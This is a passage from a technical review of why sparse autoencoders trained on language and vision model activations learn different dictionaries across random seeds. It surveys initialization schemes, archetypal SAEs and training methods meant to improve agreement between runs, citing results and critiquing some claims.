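3. Calculate the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 10.
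4. Take the strongest directions from one run and measure how much of the squared length of another run's unstable atoms lies within them.

In samples of equal size, unstable atoms had an effective rank of about 500 out of 768 dimensions (65%), compared with about 620 (81%) for stable atoms. The strongest directions from one run captured nearly as much of a second run's unstable atoms as the second run's own strongest directions did.

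Similarly, a simple classifier trained on one run to recognize unstable latents from their atoms alone worked about as well on another run. Its F1 score was around 0.7, whereas labeling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. F1 combines the share of unstable latents that the classifier identified with the share of its "unstable" labels that were correct.

Unstable atoms therefore come from a similar region of activation space in every run. But that region has hundreds of dimensions, so the overlap doesn't prove that the runs represent the same features with rotated atoms. Text contains thousands of letter patterns, and a dictionary may have room for only some of them. If one run learned "Tor" and another learned "Tro", the spaces spanned by their spelling latents could overlap just as much, even though each run had missed a real feature. Gerasimov and colleagues present the choice between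 equivalent sets of atoms as one mechanism behind unstable latents, but don't claim that it produces all of them.

### A plane with hidden atoms

To test whether this mechanism alone could be enough, they built a synthetic dictionary of 100 atoms in 32 dimensions. Eighty atoms point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in a shared plane. Each input is the sum of eight atoms, each with a coefficient of 1.

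TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic atoms almost perfectly. The other learned atoms had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, and they were a poor match for the true atoms in the plane. As a group, however, they had a lower effective rank than the generic atoms and spanned more similar spaces across runs than expected by chance, so the SAEs had recovered the plane at least approximately.

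Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this result. A cosine of at least 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46° either way, or about a quarter of a circle. If another run had 20 atoms pointing in random directions within the plane, at least one would match a given atom 99.7% of the time. A match rate of 25% means that either few learned atoms lay in the plane or most pointed partly out of it.

The data still contained enough information to locate the hidden atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs for which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents to leave approximately one true atom from the plane, and clustered the results. The cluster centers matched the true atoms much better than the SAE's own atoms did, although the method had to be given the number of atoms to look for. Explained variance didn't improve when they fixed these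 centers in the decoder and retrained the encoder, so finding the true atoms would have brought little benefit in training.

### Concepts that form curves

Searching for the right atoms may also be misguided if a concept has no natural set of directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose activations form a manifold, here a smooth curve or surface. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle and years on a helix. Moving activations along such a curve changed the model's output gradually, which suggests that the model uses the curve's shape.

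An SAE can represent a manifold with a small, fixed group of atoms that spans all of it, or it can "tile" the manifold with latents that each respond to one part. For example, suppose one run covers a circle with atoms at 0°, 120° and 240°. Non-negative coefficients on at most two neighboring atoms can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly. Atoms at 60°, 180° and 300° work equally well. The highest cosine similarity between an atom in one set and an atom in the other is 0.5, so two runs could represent the circle perfectly and share no atoms.

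Bhalla and colleagues found that in Llama, SAEs usually mix the two approaches and spread each manifold over more latents than its dimensions require. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

The atoms of different SAEs aligned only weakly, but the SAEs' patterns of activity aligned strongly when compared only on inputs from one manifold. The representation of a whole concept may therefore be much more reproducible than the atoms that make it up. This is only indirect evidence about random seeds, because the SAEs differed in design.

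### Missing, split and combined features

The best evidence that a dictionary can miss real features comes from comparing SAEs of different widths. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the wider SAE, 657 latents had no match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the narrower one. Adding these latents to the narrower SAE one at a time reduced its reconstruction error in 628 cases. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the narrower SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Adding a latent that did have a match usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

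This experiment doesn't show how often two runs of the same width miss different features. Repeating the test between runs with different seeds would help answer that, because an unshared latent that reduces another run's error must add something missing from that run.

The other latents in a wider SAE often divide up information that the narrower one already had. Bussmann and Leask found a general latent for days of the week in the 768-latent SAE that split into latents for single days in an SAE with 49,152. The general atom was close to the average of the single-day atoms, and the wide SAE also had latents that covered several days. If two runs each have room for two such latents, one might separate the weekend from the working week while the other separates the first half of the week from the second, so their latents would differ even though both divisions are accurate.

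SAEs can also combine features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a network that represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can learn each color and each shape, and then a blue square takes two active latents. An SAE with nine can learn every combination, so a blue square takes only one active latent. The sparsity penalty favors the combinations, even though they add no new information.

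Random starts could matter if the SAE in this example had seven latents. It could then learn the three colors, the three shapes and one combination, such as blue square. If the color and shape atoms are perpendicular and each has a coefficient of 1, learning this combination reduces the L1 penalty for blue squares from 2 to 1.41. Any of the nine combinations would give the same reduction for its own inputs. If all nine are equally common, two runs have a one in nine chance of learning the same one, although neither result is wrong.

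Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in real dictionaries by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the atoms of a first. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE from an average of four of 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

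The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms, so a large part of each atom lies outside these combinations. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that every latent is a basic unit that any good dictionary must contain. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe feature discovery as finding useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided further.

### Crowded atoms recur more often

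*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that the least reproducible atoms tend to have few close neighbors, the opposite of what one might expect if runs divide the same region in different ways. It defines crowding as an atom's average cosine similarity to the ten nearest atoms in its own dictionary, so calculating it takes only one run.

The paper measured how well crowding and five other statistics separated stable from unstable latents in its Pythia-70M SAEs with k = 64. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random stable latent ranks above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is chance.

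| Statistic | Used alone | The other five without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor crowding | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| Error added by removing the latent, when active | 0.802 | 0.867 |
| Average activation when active | 0.780 | 0.831 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.860 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.869 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.865 |

All six predictors together scored 0.869, and leaving out firing frequency made no difference. The added-error result fits the masking test on GPT-2 and shows that stable latents matter more on the tokens where they fire, not just because they fire more often. Crowding was also the best single predictor on GPT-2, but with a lower score of 0.698.

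A crowded atom might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong neighbor in the other run. This would fit the subspace account, because a run with many atoms in a shared space will have some atom close to any given direction. To check, the paper compared the tokens on which matched latents fired. The median correlation between a stable latent and its best match was 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest among the most crowded latents, so their matches are correct.

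This doesn't contradict the subspace results, because the check covered only stable latents, and those results concern unstable ones. Atoms can also share a small space without being crowded. The four atoms in the four-dimensional example are perpendicular to one another, yet none recurs in the other set. The check is evidence against a simple version of the splitting account, in which each run divides a dense group of related features in its own way. In these SAEs, the latents in dense groups were the most likely to recur, and they fired on nearly the same tokens.

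The paper suggests that isolated atoms may be artifacts of initialization. Atoms that barely moved from their random starting directions would be isolated, with a crowding score of only about 0.15 in a dictionary of this size. Comparing each atom with its starting direction would show how many unstable latents barely moved.

Even latents that fire together can have different effects on the network. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, by removing a latent's contribution, separately removing that of its match in another run, and comparing the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. No pairs passed when the second SAE had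 random atoms.

Li also gives a formula for the corresponding error at the layer where the latents act:

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine similarity of the atoms, ρ is the similarity of the latents' activations, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For the error to be 0.25 or less, cρ must be at least 0.87. A latent can therefore count as stable at the usual threshold of 0.7 even if removing it would change the network quite differently from removing its counterpart in another run.

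## What different starting schemes do to sparse autoencoders

Some latents that fail to recur across runs may have atoms that barely moved from their random starting directions. If so, a better start could make dictionaries agree more. Starting every run from the same point also raises agreement, but it doesn't make the learned features less dependent on initialization.

### The standard recipe

Gao and colleagues start their TopK SAEs in three steps:

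1. Give each atom a random direction and a length of one.
2. Point each encoder row in the same direction as its atom. This is a "tied" start, but training can then pull the two apart.
3. Set the offset b, which the SAE subtracts from each input and adds back to the reconstruction, to the geometric median of a sample of activations. This is the point with the smallest total distance to the sample.

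They also rescale the atoms to length one after every training step. A ReLU SAE needs this or a similar method to keep its L1 penalty meaningful. Rescaling isn't necessary for a TopK SAE, but Gao and colleagues found that it slightly reduced reconstruction error.

The tied start makes a latent useful from the first step. For example, if the input is (1, 3) and a latent's atom is (1, 0), an all-zero reconstruction has a squared error of 10. If the encoder row is also (1, 0), the latent's value is 1, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the squared error falls to 9. With an unrelated encoder row such as (0, 1), the value is 3, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error rises to 13.

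In ablations on GPT-2, the tied start substantially reduced the final error. The tied start and the auxiliary loss for dead latents together accounted for most of the drop in dead latents. Gao and colleagues also tried scaling the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the right length, but this made no difference with a tied start and was slightly harmful without one. The ablations did not measure agreement between runs.

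*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports the closest test of agreement, an experiment on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) using ReLU-type SAEs with 1,568 latents and three seeds. With a tied start, 48% of latents had a partner in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with 3.6% with an untied start. But only 1.7% of latents from the tied start passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also requires the encoder rows to match.

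The tied runs apparently also kept their atoms at length one, unlike the untied runs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tying from the effect of fixed length. A shared starting point isn't a problem here, because each run still drew its own random directions.

### Centering the activations

Starting b at the geometric median of the data matters when activations lie far from the origin. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives an example in which one dimension has a value near 1,000 for every input while the others vary around zero by about 1. If b starts at zero, the large dimension adds about 10 to the input of any latent whose encoder weight for it is 0.01, so that latent fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 is pushed down by the same amount and never fires. Starting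 b at the median removes this constant offset.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where μ is the mean activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. If b is zero and the encoder rows are random, the share of latents with a negative pre-activation on every one of N inputs is about

Φ(−C/γ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for N = 100,000. The formula gives almost no dead latents at γ = 1 and about 39% at γ = 15, roughly the γ of AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. A TopK SAE has many more dead latents, because latents with a large constant boost take up places in the top k on every input. On AlphaFold3, 98% of latents were dead before training. Centering reduced this to under 5%.

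Whether a latent starts dead in these models depends on its random direction, so different seeds leave different latents alive. Training can revive dead latents by moving b towards the mean, but this takes a long time when the mean is large. On synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

Centering can also improve the features an SAE learns. On synthetic data with γ = 40, the average similarity between learned and true features was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. If two atoms each have a similarity of 0.97 to the same true feature, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.88, so centered runs should agree well on such data.

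Centering made little difference in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which have a low γ. Much of the evidence on disagreement between seeds comes from these models, so a poorly chosen offset is unlikely to be a major cause of that disagreement.

Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* describes a different way to prevent dead latents. It leaves the decoder's offset at zero and uses a sample of the data to set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are therefore active per input at first, and a sparsity penalty that rises gradually from zero reduces that number. The team considers this initialization important for avoiding dead latents, but says it hasn't tested every choice in the recipe separately.

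### Restarting latents during training

Latents can die during training even when the SAE is initialized well. Resampling, which Simon and colleagues trace to Bricken and colleagues, periodically gives dead latents new weights that point in directions the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run in their ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, and counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired for 10 million tokens.

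Their auxiliary loss for TopK SAEs works continuously instead. It takes the error left by the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and reconstructs it as ê from the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them. It then adds ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the loss. This gives dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing what the live ones miss, and adds about 10% to the computation.

In the version Simon and colleagues tested, the auxiliary loss can't revive a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input, because the ReLU blocks its gradient. They found that the loss helped mainly by keeping other latents' pre-activations from falling below zero while training changed which latents were in the top k.

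Halfway through a run, resampling replaces part of the random start with information from the data. If it sends latents in different runs towards the same inputs, the runs in effect share part of their start. That may be why agreement briefly jumped to 0.888 in Liu's experiment. Liu calls the peak "phantom consistency" and attributes it to the training dynamics, not to learned structure. A comparison made at the peak would have wrongly suggested that resampling eliminates seed dependence.

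### Starting from activations

One can also use the data to choose the initial atoms. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) introduces Data Point Initialization, which picks one random activation vector x for each latent, subtracts the mean μ of the chosen vectors, and blends the result with a random vector r:

w = s(x − μ) + (1 − s)r.

The vector w becomes both the encoder row and the atom. The start is entirely random at s = 0 and entirely data at s = 1. The idea is to place latents where activations are common instead of spreading them evenly over all directions.

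Anthropic used s = 0.8 for SAEs on a pretrained-only version of Claude Haiku 4.5. In an SAE with 524,000 latents, the method reduced the number of active latents by about 17% and the squared error by about 4%. Since both fell, the initialization led to a better solution by the usual measures of SAE quality. The post presents these as early results and doesn't report agreement between seeds.

Initializing atoms from sampled activations doesn't remove the variation between runs, because runs that sample different activations start with different atoms. But it can make their starting dictionaries more alike than random ones. Suppose activations in a 768-dimensional space vary mainly within 100 dimensions. If 4,096 initial atoms are random directions within those 100 dimensions, an atom's closest match in another run has an average cosine of about 0.35, compared with 0.13 for random directions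 in the full space. Some of the final agreement could therefore be present before training, and the usual baseline wouldn't account for it.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) applies a related idea to the outputs of attention layers, which vary mostly within a limited subspace. Its Active Subspace Initialization places the initial latents in that subspace. This initialization and SparseAdam, an optimizer for sparse gradients, together reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in SAEs with a million latents on Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE with more live latents has more usable capacity, but different runs could still use that capacity differently.

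### Archetypal SAEs

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) made the strongest claim that tying a dictionary to the data makes it reproducible. They trained SAEs on several vision models with four seeds each. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the average similarity of matched atoms was only about 0.5. In an example with images of rabbits, the second most important concept in one run had a similarity of 0.58 to its match in another.

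Their remedy requires every atom to be a weighted average of activations:

A = CW.

The columns of C are points from the data, and each column of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. In practice, C usually holds centroids, the cluster centers found by k-means. For example, with the centroids (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the atom (1.5, 1). The possible atoms are the points in the triangle formed by the three centroids. With more centroids, they are the points in the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the centroids.

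A relaxed version adds a correction to each atom, A = CW + Λ, and limits the length of each column of Λ to δ. Fel and colleagues report that archetypal SAEs are about as consistent as classical dictionary learning methods, without losing reconstruction quality. They attribute the improvement to the geometric constraint.

### Testing the constraint and the start separately

Besides the constraint, the archetypal SAE also differed from an ordinary SAE in its initialization. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the implementation starts W as the identity matrix, so each atom begins as one of the centroids. Every run uses the same centroids, so two archetypal runs have identical dictionaries before training, although their encoder weights and batch order can differ. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random atoms.

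Brzozowski and Chung separated the two effects using the public example code for archetypal SAEs, which uses DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits. They repeated the tests on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. In both cases they first subtracted the mean activation so that a common offset wouldn't inflate the similarities. In the results below, distance is 1 minus the average cosine of matched atoms, and R² is the share of variance that the SAE explains.

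| SAE and start | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random atoms | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal without the constraint, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are identical and count as one result, because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary TopK SAE that starts at the centroids. Starting from the shared centroids without the constraint, runs agreed more closely with each other and reconstructed the data better than runs of the archetypal SAE did.

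In a second experiment, on Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung removed the shared start by giving each archetypal run its own random weights W and random corrections Λ, while keeping the same set of centroids. The distance between runs started at about 0.88 and fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs from random starts.

The archetypal runs stabilized, but more slowly than ordinary SAEs. The paper reports roughly half the rate, which overstates the gap. The distance between runs fell by about 0.53 with the archetypal constraint and 0.70 without it, although the archetypal runs ended twice as far apart.

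### How far the ablation reaches

Brzozowski and Chung used only the reference implementation's settings, and tested one class of images and one layer of one language model. They acknowledge that other settings or longer training could change the ranking. Fel and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with several vision models and up to 250 million tokens per epoch.

Preprocessing also complicates the comparison. *Archetypal SAE* reports standardizing each dimension of the activations, which includes subtracting the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. Their centered experiments therefore don't exactly reproduce either the procedure described in the paper or the public code.

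It is also unclear how far archetypal runs drift apart from a shared start. In the 50-million-token experiment on Pythia, their distance stayed at zero throughout, while the table above gives 0.170. The two experiments used different text and different distance measures, but the gap is still large for the same model and layer.

The original comparison remains flawed because it gave only the archetypal runs a shared dictionary at the start. But the ablation does not affect other claims for archetypal SAEs. Fel and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries recover known classification directions and separate artificial mixtures of images, and they report better results for the relaxed version. Brzozowski and Chung take no position on these benefits.

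The constraint may hurt reconstruction more in language models. On Pythia, R² was 0.758 with the constraint and 0.937 for an ordinary SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues also couldn't get competitive reconstructions from archetypal SAEs on text, so they left these SAEs out of their comparison.

### When a shared start is also a good one

Starting ordinary TopK runs from shared centroids made them agree more with each other but did not improve reconstruction. R² fell slightly, from 0.573 to 0.570 on DINOv2 and from 0.937 to 0.914 on Pythia.

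Brzozowski and Chung suggest that centroids may also help because they lie in dense regions of the data. Atoms that start there may not have to move as far, which would make the order of the batches matter less. Their experiment can't separate this effect from that of sharing a start, since both runs always used the same centroids.

Computing each run's centroids from a separate sample of the data would show why the dictionaries agree. If they still agreed, the data would be leading both runs to the same solution, as the spectral starting procedures for classical algorithms are designed to ensure. Another useful control would start both runs from the same random atoms. Li's experiment on Pythia-70M comes close to this, with two runs that shared all their initial weights but not their data order. Sharing the random start raised overlap, but most atoms still had no close match.

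Two SAEs that start from the same weights can have matching dictionaries without any learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays at or near its starting weights. It draws those weights either evenly from all directions or from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. If two runs shared a frozen decoder, their dictionaries would match perfectly.

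Such SAEs are still somewhat useful, which makes the problem harder to spot. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B, full training explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. But it was significantly better in only 21 of 30 on sparse probing (here, how well a single latent predicts a known concept) and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per condition, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. Still, a dictionary could show perfect agreement and respectable scores largely because of its initialization.

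### Starts taken from other SAEs

A run can also start with weights from an earlier SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes one such method, Distilled Matryoshka SAEs, by Martin-Linares and Ling (2025). After each training run, the method scores latents by their contribution to the language model's next-token loss, then copies the encoder rows of the best ones into the next run and freezes them. Repeating this left a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. This shows that these latents kept scoring well, but not that independent runs would have found them, because each new run received their encoder rows from the previous one.

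Gerasimov and colleagues drew on many independent runs instead. They built a new dictionary from atoms that had already recurred across seeds:

1. Go through the atoms of several GPT-2 SAEs one by one, and add an atom to the pool only if its cosine similarity to every atom already there is below 0.7.
2. Estimate each pooled atom's reappearance probability from the same set of SAEs.
3. Start a new SAE with the 16,384 most probable atoms.
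4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for each original SAE.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents. Its scores were mixed on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. The sparse probing score rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and the automated interpretability score from 0.818 to 0.850, but two measures of how well latents isolate a concept fell, one from 0.269 to 0.258 and the other from 0.107 to 0.090.

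Gerasimov and colleagues also started SAEs from the least probable atoms in the pool. After the same brief training, these explained less variance than an SAE started from random weights, so starting from a finished SAE's atoms does not always help. A uniform sample of the pool gave results between those of the most and least probable atoms.

This is better evidence for a good start than the archetypal comparison, because the selected atoms recurred across source runs that began with different weights. But the new dictionary scores as stable partly because the method chose atoms that often appear in ordinary SAEs, which is what the score measures. The score doesn't measure whether two dictionaries built from separate pools would agree. Gerasimov and colleagues also note that the method needs several complete training runs, so it doesn't show that one run could be equally stable without reconstructing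 less accurately.

The pool also has too few highly reproducible atoms to fill a whole dictionary. Only about half the latents in an ordinary run are stable, and these are largely the same from run to run, so the method has to include less reliable atoms to reach 16,384 atoms. In the example shown, the lowest reappearance probability among the selected atoms was about 0.3.

With further training, some of the selected atoms drifted towards even lower probabilities. Gerasimov and colleagues think this suggests that less reproducible directions can be useful for reconstruction. The drift also means the training objective doesn't keep the dictionary at its more reproducible starting point, so some of the gain could disappear in a longer run.

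## Training methods meant to make runs converge

A reproducible initialization helps little if training then moves the dictionary away from it. Several methods therefore change the loss, the encoder or the training data. Their developers usually test them by training SAEs from different seeds and comparing the finished dictionaries. In one method, several SAEs train together and are penalized for differing, so the penalty accounts for part of their agreement.

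### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. The first allows negative coefficients, so the SAE keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. If a feature's coefficient can have either sign, an ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents to represent it, with atoms a and −a, while an SAE with signed coefficients needs only one.

The second change is a penalty on atoms that overlap. For a set S of unit-length atoms, the penalty is

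R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos²(aᵢ, aⱼ),

which equals the average squared distance from 1 of the eigenvalues in their restricted isometry condition. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.6 give R = 0.36. For each input, S contains the 2k latents with the largest pre-activations in absolute value. Half of these are active, and the rest are the closest competitors, which tend to overlap with the active ones. The loss includes R with a weight of 0.1.

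The third change is an encoder that refines its code over five steps:

f ← AbsTopK(Mf + E(x − b)).

Here AbsTopK is the signed version of TopK, M is a learned matrix, and f starts at zero. The first step is the ordinary encoder, and later steps adjust each latent using the values of the others. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.6, k = 2, and the input is exactly the first atom. If the encoder rows equal the atoms, the first step gives the code (1, 0.6), which wrongly includes the second atom. With zeros on the diagonal of M and −0.6 elsewhere, the next steps give (0.64, 0), (1, 0.22), (0.87, 0) and (1, 0.08), which approach the correct code (1, 0).

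Nelson and colleagues tested each version on synthetic data and on Pythia-160M, both with 4,096 latents, 768 dimensions and k = 40. Atom agreement below is the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms matched one-to-one, and code overlap is the intersection over union of the sets of active latents.

| SAE | Synthetic: atom agreement | Synthetic: error | Pythia: atom agreement | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: error |
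|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.447 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Signed latents | 0.935 | 0.318 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Signed latents and penalty | 0.933 | 0.318 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| All three changes | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

Signed latents account for most of the improvement on synthetic data, partly because the true coefficients there are equally likely to be positive or negative. An SAE without negative coefficients would need 8,192 latents to represent all 4,096 features in both directions. On Pythia-160M, where this symmetry isn't guaranteed, the gain is smaller but still clear, and code overlap rises more than atom agreement. Reconstruction error rises by about 7%.

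The penalty did not improve atom agreement in either of these tests. On a harder synthetic dataset whose true atoms form clusters, it raised agreement from 0.804 to 0.843. On Pythia-160M, the dictionaries learned with the penalty gave more consistent codes when a standard sparse-coding solver replaced the encoder, with code overlap between runs rising from 0.398 to 0.472. With the SAE's own encoder, however, the penalty lowered overlap from 0.631 to 0.526.

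### Why better reconstruction did not bring agreement

On synthetic data, the multistep encoder recovered the same dictionary almost perfectly in every run. On Pythia-160M, it had the lowest error of the four versions but also the lowest agreement between runs. The pattern was the same on the vision model DINOv2, where atom agreement was 0.836 for TopK, 0.862 with signed latents and 0.807 with all three changes.

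Nelson and colleagues infer that the encoder's limited expressiveness is no longer the main obstacle, since the multistep encoder could find good codes in both settings. They attribute the remaining gap to optimization, with runs settling at different solutions. On real activations, the standard solver gave less consistent codes than the SAE's own encoder in every version. They take this as a sign that training is more complicated on real data than on synthetic data.

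This explanation is plausible but not established. The synthetic data came from a dictionary of exactly the right width, while the activations of a real network may permit many dictionaries that fit about equally well. A more expressive encoder could then make any of them easier to use, which would lower both the error and the agreement. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs may be too small to represent the data and call for tests at more sizes.

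The changes also had mixed effects on SAEBench scores. The multistep version preserved the language model's predictions best, with a loss of 3.906 compared with 3.974 for TopK. Scores for detecting known concepts were almost equal, between 0.906 and 0.909. TopK did best at removing spurious correlations, scoring 0.381 compared with 0.330 for signed latents and 0.293 for the multistep version. This test sets latents to zero, which may favor TopK because a zero in TopK more clearly means that a concept is absent. Training the full version took about five hours, compared with four for TopK.

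### Penalizing large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the size of the weights themselves:

λ(‖E‖² + ‖A‖²).

When the atoms have a fixed length of one, the second term is constant, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. If a latent contributes too little to reconstruction to offset the penalty on its encoder weights, those weights shrink towards zero. The penalty is meant to leave the same useful latents in every run.

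On MNIST, with a tied start and unit-length atoms, the share of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule rose from 1.7% to 22.5%. But for the same SAEs, the average cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbor in another run fell from 0.48 to 0.39, probably because that average includes dead latents.

The paper then trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds. The strictly shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAE examined most closely, with k = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 latents alive. If 35% of those are shared, about 590 latents are shared, compared with at most 330 before. Most of the rise in the percentage therefore comes from removing latents that did not match.

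The baseline was also unusually poor. Fewer than 10% of its atoms had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, while *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that 64% of latents on Pythia-70M recurred in both other runs after a billion tokens. Longer training or a smaller dictionary might have produced much of the same improvement. The paper that reports this baseline suggests that an unpenalized SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but does not test this.

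The penalty appeared to make latents more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's atom to the model's activations to change its output. As judged by a language model, steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures cover only latents for which the automated method produced a valid explanation: 185 of the 300 sampled with the penalty, and all 300 sampled without it. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%.

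### Matching each encoder row to its atom

Brzozowski and Chung, who traced the agreement of archetypal SAEs to their shared starting point, propose their own remedy in *Aligned Training*. They observe that in ordinary SAEs, the inner product of a latent's encoder row and its atom tends to be close to either 1 or 0. Latents with a product near 0 are less interpretable and less likely to have a match in another dictionary.

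Their method fixes this inner product at 1. The SAE learns a free vector z for each latent, and the encoder row is

e = z + αa, with α = (1 − ⟨z, a⟩)/‖a‖².

For example, if a = (1, 0) and z = (0.4, 0.5), then α = 0.6 and the encoder row is (1, 0.5). Without biases, an input of 3a gives this latent a value of 3, so the latent alone reconstructs the input exactly. The row can still tilt in directions perpendicular to the atom. Tying the encoder to the decoder prevents this, but it made reconstruction worse in the paper's tests.

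The constraint fixes only one of the 2,304 numbers in each encoder row of a Gemma-2-2B SAE, and two completely different dictionaries can both satisfy it. The paper therefore overstates its effect in arguing that it removes a rotational freedom that lets different seeds produce different dictionaries. A simpler explanation for better agreement is that the method almost eliminates dead latents, which rarely match across runs and made up about 20% of ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents.

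Aligned TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents and k = 20, were closer to each other than ordinary ones throughout training, as measured by the distance from each atom to its nearest neighbor in the other run. The method also improved reconstruction at most settings and adds no hyperparameters. Aligned SAEs were better at removing spurious correlations on Pythia-160M, but ordinary SAEs were slightly better on Gemma when few latents were active.

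### Putting the latents in order

Another way to narrow the choice of dictionaries is to make the order of the latents matter. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) trained autoencoders while randomly cutting off the later units, so the earlier ones had to carry the most important information. The paper proved that, in a simple case, this recovers the principal components of the data, the directions along which it varies most.

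Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, apply the idea to TopK SAEs. Let x̂ₗ be the reconstruction from only the first l latents in the dictionary. Their loss is

Σₗ p(l)‖x − x̂ₗ‖²,

where p(l) is the weight given to each cutoff. Matryoshka SAEs use a similar loss with only a few cutoffs, so the order within each group of latents remains arbitrary.

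Suppose 60% of inputs are (1, 0) and 40% are (0, 1). With both atoms, the reconstruction is perfect in either order. With only the first atom, the average error is 0.4 if that atom represents the common feature and 0.6 if it represents the rare one. The ordered loss is therefore lower when the common feature comes first.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under the spark condition and with non-negative coefficients, any global minimum of this loss is the true dictionary in order of frequency. The theorem is false as stated. If the rare input is changed to (0.8, 0.6), with k = 1 and equal weight on the two cutoffs, the true dictionary has a loss of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Using the atom (1, 0) for both inputs leaves an error of 0.36 on the rare one at either cutoff, which gives a lower loss of 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144. The proof fails because minimizing the average over all cutoffs does not necessarily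 minimize the error with every latent available. In practice, merging similar features can produce a lower loss than keeping them separate.

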